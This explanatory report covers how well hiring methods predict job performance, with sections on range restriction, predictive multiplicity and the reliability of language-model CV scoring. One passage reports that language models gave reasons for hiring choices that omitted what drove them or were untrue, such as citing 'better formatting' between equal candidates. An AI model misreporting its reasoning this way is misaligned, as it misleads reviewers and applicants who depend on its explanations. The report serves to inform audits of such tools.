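For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the validity of several selection methods at about 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered most of these figures, typically by 0.1 to 0.2, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), and set the old and new figures side by side in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column below gives the value they expect validity to exceed in nine out of ten settings.

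| Method | 1998 | Revised | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by which answers went with good performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample (the applicant does a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
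| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

An average can mislead an employer whose setting is unusual. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but the middle 80 per cent of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66, partly because some organisations design the interview better than others. A cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, whose average validity is slightly lower but whose validity is higher in the worst settings. Combining methods also helps. In a simulation, six methods together reached a validity of 0.61, and still reached 0.56 without the ability test.

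These figures cover traditional methods. Sackett and colleagues had no comparable body of evidence for game-based tests, automated video interviews or software that scores text, so a vendor of such a product cannot apply the 0.42 for structured interviews to it.

### Why the estimates fell

Some figures fell because newer studies replaced older ones, as with work samples. The 1998 figure for job experience was based on how long current employees had been in the job, while the new one is based on experience before hiring. The figure for ability tests fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a statistical correction.

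The correction deals with range restriction. If Tarn hires only people with high test scores, its staff all have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict little about which of them do well. Researchers want to know how well it would predict among all applicants, so they adjust the correlation upwards:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of the hires' scores is 0.6 times that of the applicants' scores, so U is 1.67. A correlation of 0.20 among those hires then gives an estimated correlation of 0.32 among all applicants.

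In about 80 per cent of validity studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had hired them by other means, such as interviews, so their test scores cover nearly the full range. Sackett and colleagues found that the standard deviation of their scores is usually at least 90 per cent of the applicants', so correcting for the difference would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.22. Earlier researchers had taken large correction factors from studies of applicants and applied them to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues preferred not to correct results without a sound basis, accepting that some would be slightly too low.

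Other specialists dispute this. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that missing information about range restriction doesn't show that there was none. It also points out that restriction is greater for ability tests, where the ratio of employees' to applicants' standard deviations averages around 0.7, than for personality traits, where it averages around 0.9. With a ratio of 0.7, the formula above would raise the validity of ability tests from 0.31 to 0.42.

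Much of the argument over ability tests concerns data from the US Employment Service, which tested workers in hundreds of jobs. Hunter had no applicant scores for these jobs, so in 1983 he used the pooled scores of workers in all of them instead. The pooled standard deviation was about 50 per cent larger than the average within a job, which implied a large correction. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) repeats the analysis on newer data of similar size, about 38,000 people. It first reduces the pooled figure by 10 per cent, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. The remaining difference is only 6 per cent. The paper also cites a reanalysis of the older data that, after the same reduction, gives a ratio of 0.86. By the formula above, this would put the validity of ability tests at about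 0.35.

Their reply also cites a 1984 review of ability tests that found a validity of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants whose employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 where the employer used the scores to hire. This fits their view that restriction is worst when the employer uses the test itself to hire.

In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the new ranking misleading because it compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these objections have nothing to do with their rule about when to correct. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) defends the continued use of ability tests. In *A Contemporary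 Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a corrected validity of only 0.22.

Range restriction may well make some of the new figures too low, and it weakens the case for ranking one method above another when their average validities are close. But the dispute makes little difference to a judgement about one applicant. Even if ability tests had a validity of 0.5, 28 per cent of people who scored one standard deviation above average would perform below average at work.

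### The applicants nobody hired

Range restriction is one result of selective labels, which means that employers learn outcomes only for the people they select. The formula can correct for a narrow range of scores if the analyst knows how the employer chose its staff, but it helps much less when the employer hired partly on unrecorded impressions.

Suppose Tarn sorts 400 applicants by test score and by the impression they made in an interview. The table shows how many in each group would perform well.

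| | Strong interview | Weak interview | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Low score | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Tarn's test predicts performance among all applicants, but not among the people Tarn hires. Tarn hires all 200 high scorers and the 100 low scorers who interviewed well, and rejects the 100 people with a low score and a weak interview. Of those hired, 120 of the high scorers and 60 of the low scorers perform well, which is 60 per cent of each group. An analyst with Tarn's staff records, or a recruiter who remembers how well her low-scoring hires did, would wrongly conclude that the test doesn't predict performance, because the low scorers Tarn hired were an unusually good selection.

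Staff records can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If managers know who scored well and give those people better training, the high scorers may do better because of the training.

Testing current employees does not solve the problem. Sackett and colleagues note that applicants have more reason than employees to present themselves favourably in a personality questionnaire, while employees may try less hard on a difficult ability test. Some of the worst performers may also have lost their jobs and some of the best may have been promoted, though Sackett and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the figures.

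Every validity claim therefore depends on who was in the study. A buyer should ask whether the vendor tested applicants or existing staff, whether the employer used the scores to choose them, and what else the employer considered. The most direct check is to hire some applicants regardless of their scores and interviews, but few employers would accept the cost.

### Chance and measurement error

Much of what determines Pike's performance will happen after Tarn hires her. Her manager may leave, or a relative may fall ill. A longer application form would not reveal either event, so better testing cannot remove this uncertainty.

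Measurement error is easier to reduce. If Pike took the test again next week, she would probably get a somewhat different score. Suppose scores from two sittings correlate at 0.8, a respectable figure. Two applicants who were half a standard deviation apart the first time would swap places about a third of the time. A longer test or a second sitting would make swaps less common. The range of −1.6 to +2.2 already allows for this error, because a less reliable test has lower validity.

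The performance records contain errors too. Researchers usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and Sackett and colleagues assume a reliability of 0.60, roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. A later analysis found only 0.46 for managerial jobs. Published validities normally include a correction for this unreliability. For ability tests, that correction alone raises the correlation from 0.24 to the reported 0.31. HR staff who compare test scores with their own company's appraisals should expect a correlation closer to 0.24.

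*Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* discusses a more optimistic argument by Foster and colleagues (2024). Part of every performance rating reflects the rater. They argue that if researchers count only the part that reflects the employee, selection tests explain more of it than even the highest earlier estimates suggested. This may be a fairer measure of the test, but it doesn't make next year's appraisal easier to predict.

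### Equally good models, different answers

Pike's score also depends on which model the vendor chose. Developers can usually build many models that are almost equally accurate overall. Researchers call these a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of a murder conflict (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025). *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models in such a set make conflicting predictions about the same person. One model might give Pike 0.62, above Tarn's threshold of 0.5, and another 0.47, below it.

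Two equally accurate models can agree about every applicant or disagree about many of them. Tarn's original software was wrong about 140 of its 400 applicants. Suppose a second model is also wrong about 140. If both are wrong about the same 140 people, they make identical recommendations. If their errors don't overlap at all, they disagree about 280 people, or 70 per cent of the applicants.

Real models fall in between. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of reoffending predictions, concludes that the overlap between predictions matters more than the number of good models, and that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. The problem can still be large. In one admissions experiment, two models put over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the score range.

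*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes earlier work which found that predictions vary most near the decision boundary, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. An applicant who scores 0.52 is therefore more likely than one who scores 0.95 to get a different decision from another equally good model. When places are limited, the boundary is a position in the ranking, such as 60th if Tarn's recruiter reads only the top 60 CVs. The question for Pike is then whether another equally good model would have put Pike in the top 60.

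Researchers disagree about whether this makes a decision arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* argues that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so an accurate model isn't arbitrary. Relying on one model may still be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use on a large scale. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues from the applicant's side that people whose predictions vary a lot from model to model can't tell which applications deserve more effort, and that every software update may change their result again.

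Vendors can reduce the problem by combining several models and withholding a recommendation when they conflict. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested this on medical tasks and found that it improved accuracy and stability. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems look for equally accurate models and tell the organisations using those systems about conflicting predictions. Such a conflict gives a reviewer reason to treat the case as close and look for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the reviewer's first impression is right.

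### The same person in different groups

Even without competing models, no single group's record gives Pike's probability of staying a year. Suppose 60 per cent of all Tarn's applicants would stay, 70 per cent of those who live nearby, and 45 per cent of those who have worked in a call centre. Pike belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Combining the descriptions is sensible, but the number of matching records shrinks quickly. If Tarn has records of only 12 people who live nearby and have worked in a call centre, and seven of them stayed, the figure of 58 per cent is more specific to Pike but very uncertain. Building a model involves a similar compromise over which characteristics to use and how much weight to give them. The model's 0.62 is an estimate for people who resemble Pike in the characteristics it uses. A model that uses other facts about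 her can give a different estimate, and both can be well calibrated.

### When employers share a vendor

An unlucky score matters more if it carries over from one employer to the next. Bommasani and colleagues measured this in the pymetrics records, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from the software, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten.

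Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions were unrelated. If every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average in these data, about 3 per cent of people applying to four positions would get no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

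One reason is that employers sometimes used the same model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, different models used the same game results. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any other applications in that time. If someone played badly because of a headache, those results could count against them at several employers.

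For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. This supports the idea that a shared vendor makes outcomes more alike, but the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers looking for similar qualities would reject some of the same people even if each used its own method.

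When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score 939 applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to only a few jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, an applicant had to apply to 25 before the risk of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recruiter who learns that two other firms have turned an applicant down should therefore find out whether they used the same vendor, since both rejections may come from one set of test results.

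## Can scores from language models be read the same way?

Joan Pike's 0.62 came from software that had searched past employees' records for factors associated with staying a year. Many newer products get their scores from a large language model instead. These scores may look the same on screen, but they can't be read as probabilities until someone has compared such scores with what happened to earlier applicants.

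### A number written as text

A language model continues a text one piece at a time. To score an applicant, the software sends the model a job description, a CV and a scoring rubric, and the model writes a reply that contains a number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a typical rubric, which runs from 1, for a CV with almost nothing in common with the job, to 10, for one that fits closely in every important respect.

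The instructions can be more elaborate. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026), in *AutoScreen-FW*, told a model that it was a leading expert on Japanese graduate hiring with 25 years' experience. They gave it criteria such as concrete examples and correct grammar, and asked it to score content, structure and language from 0 to 10. The model then had to label each CV as high or low quality "without relying on any fixed formula or threshold".

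Language models have learned from a vast amount of text, so their scores for CVs may well be related to who does well at work. But this procedure doesn't use any information about what happened to previous applicants. If Tarn Insurance asked a language model for the probability that Pike would stay a year, it would produce a percentage whether or not anyone had ever tested such percentages. Unless a developer has rescaled the scores against outcomes, an 80 is a mark out of 100 rather than a probability.

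### Do the scores follow the qualifications?

Few studies have tested language models' scores against later job performance. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that earlier studies compared models with recruiters' ratings or with lists of people employers had already hired, and recruiters make mistakes too. One of these studies, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), found that a purpose-built hiring model did better than general language models, but the purpose-built model belonged to the authors' company.

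Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing pairs of CVs in which one candidate was better by design. They started from 186 real job advertisements and used language models to write, for each job, a CV that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three that the advertisement listed as preferred. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows how often four of the models picked the better candidate. The ranges cover two sets of CVs written by different models.

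| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Refusals to choose made up 94 per cent of Llama's failures, which is why its 44 per cent is lower than a coin toss would score. When two candidates for a software job had the same qualifications, the right response was to decline to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99 per cent of the time and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 18 per cent. With real CVs from Reddit, edited in the same way, the models picked the better candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often.

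All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones mostly did better, so today's best models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But recruitment products don't necessarily use the best models. Talenteria (2026), a vendor of recruitment software, confirmed that it was still using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation early this year. Even a perfect result would show only that a model can detect when a CV lacks a listed skill. Finding out whether people with that skill do the job better would require data on outcomes.

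*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same kind of CV to compare six ways of asking for a judgement. The study ran each of 210 CVs through four models 20 times. The CVs were for 14 jobs in India, ranging from software engineer to surgeon. The six formats were a shortlist-or-reject decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four. The next table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the average judgement dropped when a CV lost one required qualification.

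| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

A reviewer who sees only "recommended" misses most of the information that the model could have given. Removing three required qualifications from a CV lowered the 0–100 score in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model, but it lowered Nemotron's shortlisting rate in only two. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax gave the original CV an average score of 72.0, the version without three required skills 59.5, and the version with three extra skills 81.2, but it shortlisted all three every time.

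The finer scores don't reliably fall when a CV lacks evidence of a required skill. The advertisement for a mid-level engineer required both databases and automated testing. Removing the evidence of database skills lowered a candidate's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS and 4 with DeepSeek, but removing the evidence of testing raised DeepSeek's score by 2 points. The checklists were no more reliable, since the models detected a missing required qualification between 26 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Human experts' judgements of these CVs also varied, and about 80 per cent agreed with the intended order.

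### Every model has its own scale

Roy and colleagues also found the cutoff, on a 0–100 scale, that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject applicants. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An applicant scored 65 would therefore typically be shortlisted if the score came from MiniMax or Nemotron, but rejected if it came from DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. These cutoffs are based only on each model's own decisions, so they don't show which score predicts good work. But an employer that keeps its cutoff at 70 when its vendor changes models may unintentionally start rejecting a different share of applicants.

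Xu and colleagues found large differences even between models from one company. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3 assess 1,655 Japanese CVs, which consisted mainly of answers to open questions such as why the applicant wanted the job. Although the three models received the same instructions, they did not all agree on whether a CV was of high or low quality for 39 per cent of the CVs. GPT-5.1 gave the most favourable ratings.

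The CVs came without recruiters' decisions or later outcomes, so nobody knows which of the three models was right. Xu and colleagues tested smaller models by treating each of the three models' labels in turn as correct. One smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was 86 per cent accurate against GPT-5.1's labels and 61 per cent accurate against GPT-5.2's. A buyer told that a screening tool is "86 per cent accurate" therefore needs to know whose answers counted as correct.

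Asking a model to compare candidates directly avoids the problem of differing scales, but the order of the CVs then affects its choice. All four of Roy and colleagues' models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, Nemotron by 58 per cent and DeepSeek by 45 per cent. When the stronger CV came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. With four CVs, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. Chen and Xiao, whose study appears below, avoided this effect by having models score each CV separately. But separate scores are poorly calibrated across candidates, a problem that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also describes.

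### The same CV twice

A model trained on Tarn's records would normally give Pike 0.62 every time it ran. A language model may give different scores, because its software usually picks among likely next words partly at random. Developers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), repeat tests are still needed, because small differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced updates can also change the result.

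In *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the British campaign group Privacy International describes testing two recruitment products, Talenteria and Manatal. Its staff set up ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, so with a cutoff of 6 the same person would have passed sometimes and failed at other times. Manatal was more consistent with one CV, scoring it 28 per cent eight times out of ten, but it gave another both 55 and 78 per cent. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, a tester who repeated the same scripted answers got scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

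The test was small, with two real people's CVs and free trial accounts. In its reply, Talenteria acknowledged that some variability is possible and said human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved to OpenAI's GPT-5 models and changed its scoring, and it releases a new version about once a month. The test results may therefore no longer apply, and a recruiter's sense of what a score of 7 means may also be out of date.

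Vendors may answer such concerns by citing a reliability coefficient, which can hide how much individual scores vary. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.992 for DeepSeek's marking of short written answers, but two runs gave the same answer an identical mark only 72 per cent of the time. The coefficient was for marks averaged over several runs, whereas an applicant is usually scored only once.

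Language models can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested them on school essays and found that most gave very stable marks. But on three of the four sets of essays, even the best model was no closer to the reference marks than two trained human raters were to each other. Averaging more runs didn't help, because "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone much the same score will look both stable and fair.

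### The same facts in different words

Two applicants with equal experience may describe it very differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 imaginary candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five ways. These were the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose, and one with the kind of jumbled layout that results when software extracts text from a file. A program checked that the rewritten versions kept the facts.

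Six small open models then scored every CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared candidates' scores in pairs. In their main results, changing the presentation changed the outcome of 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78 per cent of pairs, but 29.6 per cent of its decisions still changed. Some of these changes matter little, because a tie that becomes a narrow lead counts as a change. Others can correct a mistake. With simple keyword matching, only about 5 per cent of decisions changed, but it identified the stronger candidate less than half the time. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

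Privacy International found a similar effect in the two commercial products. Each tester had ChatGPT write a second CV from their real job history and the job advertisement. Both products scored these CVs higher than the ones the testers had written themselves, although one of the ChatGPT versions contained the unfilled placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The higher scores may be due to matching terms rather than AI writing itself, because a CV that repeats the advertisement contains more of those terms, as Talenteria noted.

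*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) also tested language models on confident and hesitant versions of interview answers with equivalent content, and the models favoured the confident versions. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames, but changing the name could still change an individual score. GPT-OSS gave otherwise identical CVs 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. There were also gaps in the other direction, so a fair average can hide erratic treatment of individuals.

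The wording of the employer's instructions also affects the results. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their instructions by hand, Gemma 3 12B went from choosing the better candidate in 96 per cent of software-job pairs to 69 per cent, while GPT-5 stayed at 94 per cent. A recruiter who rewords a rubric partway through hiring may therefore be scoring later applicants on a different scale.

### Do the written reasons match the decisions?

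Language models can explain every score fluently, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. In its example, a model comparing two potential nurses favours a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man by 74 to 26 per cent. If her age or sex affected that answer, an explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving skills would be incomplete.

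Researchers have found that language models' explanations can omit what influenced a decision or give a false reason for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on deciding whom to interview and found characteristics that changed the decisions but rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. Castleman and colleagues read some of the justifications models gave for choosing between equally qualified candidates. Some models acknowledged that the two were equal and then gave an untrue reason for preferring one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

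Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small language models' explanations for rejecting a candidate by supplying whatever the model had said was missing. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and ran the question again. In one set of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two additions changed the choice, the missing fact did so 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the result did not clearly hold with other models or with more options, so the stated reason seems to have mattered only some of the time.

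However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' explanations help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and finds that they do. The explanations may therefore contain useful information even when they are incomplete.

The summaries that accompany these scores seldom explain how the number was reached. One of Privacy International's testers received 7 out of 10 from Talenteria, with a summary that mentioned less than three years of relevant experience and a lack of depth in human rights. The summary didn't explain why the score was 7 rather than 4, and its wording varied between identical applications.

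A reviewer can still check a written reason against the CV. If the reason given is that Pike has no experience with customers, but her CV lists two years in a call centre, the reviewer should discount the score. Checking is easier when the rubric uses observable criteria. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme that replaced vague criteria with observable ones, such as whether applicants had applied for competitive opportunities. The programme's coordinator could then verify the scores more easily against the passages the model cited.

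### Checks an HR team can run

An HR team can run most of these tests itself with a dummy vacancy and invented or consenting applicants. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a procedure for repeat scoring, in which testers sent one CV to ten identical vacancies and then ten times to a single vacancy.

Suppose Tarn tests a language-model tool with a cutoff of 70 and scores Pike's CV ten times, getting these results: 62, 66, 66, 68, 68, 70, 70, 72, 72 and 76. She passes five times out of ten, and the standard deviation is about 4 points. If other applicants' scores vary as much, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7. Two equally good CVs would then score within about 11 points of each other roughly 95% of the time (1.96 × 5.7), so a recruiter should not treat a smaller gap as evidence that one applicant is better. Averaging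 ten runs for each applicant would reduce this margin to about 3.5 points, but it would not correct a bias that affects every run.

The next check is to rewrite the CV without changing the facts, such as by turning bullet points into paragraphs, using the advertisement's vocabulary or saving it in another file format. If the average score changes much more than it does between repeat runs, the score partly reflects presentation. A third check is to delete a required qualification and see whether the score drops, because a tool that ignores the content could pass the first two checks by giving the same score every time.

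If the tool compares candidates, the team should run each pair in both orders and treat the result as a tie when the winner changes. Roy and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders of four CVs. In daily use, the team can try a few random orders to check whether the same person keeps coming first.

None of this shows that high scorers do better at work. To find out, the team needs the table of scores and outcomes used to check calibration. But if Tarn records this month's scores and waits a year to see who stays, the vendor's monthly updates may have replaced the scoring system a dozen times by then.

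An employer using a language model can avoid the wait if it has kept its old applications and may lawfully use them. Tarn can run the current version on the CVs of people it hired two years ago, exactly as they submitted them, and compare the scores with what it now knows about those people. It can repeat this after each major update. The results will cover only people whom Tarn hired, so selective labels will distort them. A small employer that has to rely on the vendor's results should also ask which model version and rubric produced them.

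## Do recruiters who overrule a score choose better people?

Recruiters who overrule a score usually don't choose better people, as far as researchers can tell. Researchers have tested since the 1920s whether people can weigh the facts about an applicant better than a formula can, and have seldom found that they do. In the most direct evidence from real hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that managers who more often hired against a test's recommendation chose people who left sooner.

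### Formulas against experts

Mechanical combination uses a fixed rule, such as adding up test marks, to turn information about a person into a prediction. In holistic judgement, someone considers the same information and forms an overall view. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in a 1954 book that drew on about 20 studies. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the fixed rule did at least as well as the experts in every study.

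Some of the formulas were very simple. In a 1943 study, Sarbin predicted college freshmen's grades from only an aptitude test and their high school record. Counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from psychiatric diagnosis to success in a job. The formula was clearly better in 64 of them, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A method counted as clearly better if it led by at least about 60 per cent correct predictions to 50. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and their experience made little difference. The eight studies that the experts won had nothing obvious in common.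 A formula is therefore rarely worse than an expert, though often no better, and it is usually cheaper to apply.

Few of those studies were about hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of employees and students, with 25 samples in which both a formula and human experts had predicted the same outcome. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

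| Outcome | Samples | Formula, weights refined over time | Formula, weights fitted once | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula has two columns because a formula fitted to one group of people predicts less well for the next. The lower figure is for an employer that fits the weights once and applies them unchanged to new applicants. The higher figure is for an employer that keeps improving the weights as it collects more data.

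Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent, since its validity of 0.44 is 57 per cent higher than the 0.28 for holistic judgement. With the lower figure of 0.40 for the formula, the improvement is 43 per cent. In the earlier example, where Tarn Insurance hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, holistic judgement would give it 69 above-average performers. A formula would give it 77 with a validity of 0.40, or 80 with a validity of 0.44.

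The evidence on promotion is weaker, because with the lower figure the formula predicted advancement no better than the experts did. The training result comes from only 188 people. Even the job performance figure has a flaw. One of its nine samples compares experts from one review with a formula from another, and the experts may not have had the information the formula used. Still, the formula had the higher correlation in all nine samples, and in 24 of the 25 across all outcomes, before any allowance for fitting. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, where faculty ratings predicted better.

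### Why judgement loses

According to Kuncel and colleagues, experts are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. One reason is that they weight the same fact differently from one person to the next. Suppose Joan Pike and another applicant both score 80 on Tarn's test and 60 in the interview. A formula that weights the two equally gives both applicants 70. A recruiter impressed by Pike's test might give it 75 per cent of the weight, which gives Pike 75. If the recruiter then remembers the other applicant mainly for his interview and gives that 75 per cent, he gets 65, ten points less than Pike, even though their test and interview scores are the same.

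Psychologists describe this with the lens model, which splits the validity of a person's judgements into parts. If the person has no insight beyond the facts in the formula, the relation is:

validity of the judgements = Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Rₑ is the validity of the best formula, G is how closely the recruiter's usual weights match that formula, and Rₛ is how consistently she applies them. Suppose Rₑ is 0.44, and her weights are close to the formula's (G = 0.9) but she applies them unevenly (Rₛ = 0.7). Her judgements then have a validity of 0.44 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.28. The values of G and Rₛ are invented, but fairly ordinary failings like these could produce the whole gap between the formula and recruiters in predicting job performance.

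A program that copied the recruiter's usual weights and applied them the same way every time would have a validity of 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.40. It would predict better than she does because it is consistent, even though it uses no information that she lacks. Researchers have found this repeatedly when they build a formula from an expert's past judgements.

Recruiters' departures from their usual weights would make sense if they reflected real insight into the case. The full lens model has a term for such insight, which Kuncel and colleagues report is typically zero or very small. Averaging several people's ratings helps because their inconsistencies partly cancel out.

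Recruiters also respond to things that don't predict performance. In *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct*, Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (2014) note that irrelevant information and applicants' remarks distracted people making hiring decisions. Unstructured interviews contain plenty of both, and their average validity is only about 0.19 on the revised estimates. Hoffman and colleagues also cite work by Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates. A recruiter who has spent half an hour with Pike may therefore feel entitled to overrule the score even though she has learned little that is relevant to the job.

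### Fifteen firms and a traffic-light test

In most of these comparisons, experts make predictions themselves, whereas a recruiter with a decision-support system sees a recommendation and can accept or override it. Hoffman and colleagues studied this situation at 15 firms that had introduced the same vendor's job test. The jobs were low-skilled service work similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in job situations. The vendor's algorithm then rated 48 per cent of them green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged their HR managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred. The records made after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

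Hoffman and colleagues mainly measured how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and new staff spent their first weeks in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, even though managers were free to ignore it.

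To measure how often managers overruled the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted "exceptions". They looked at all the applicants whom one manager was considering at one location in one month. Each yellow hire counted as one exception for every green applicant left unhired, and each red hire as one for every green or yellow applicant left unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible:

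exception rate = [yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × (unhired greens + unhired yellows)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

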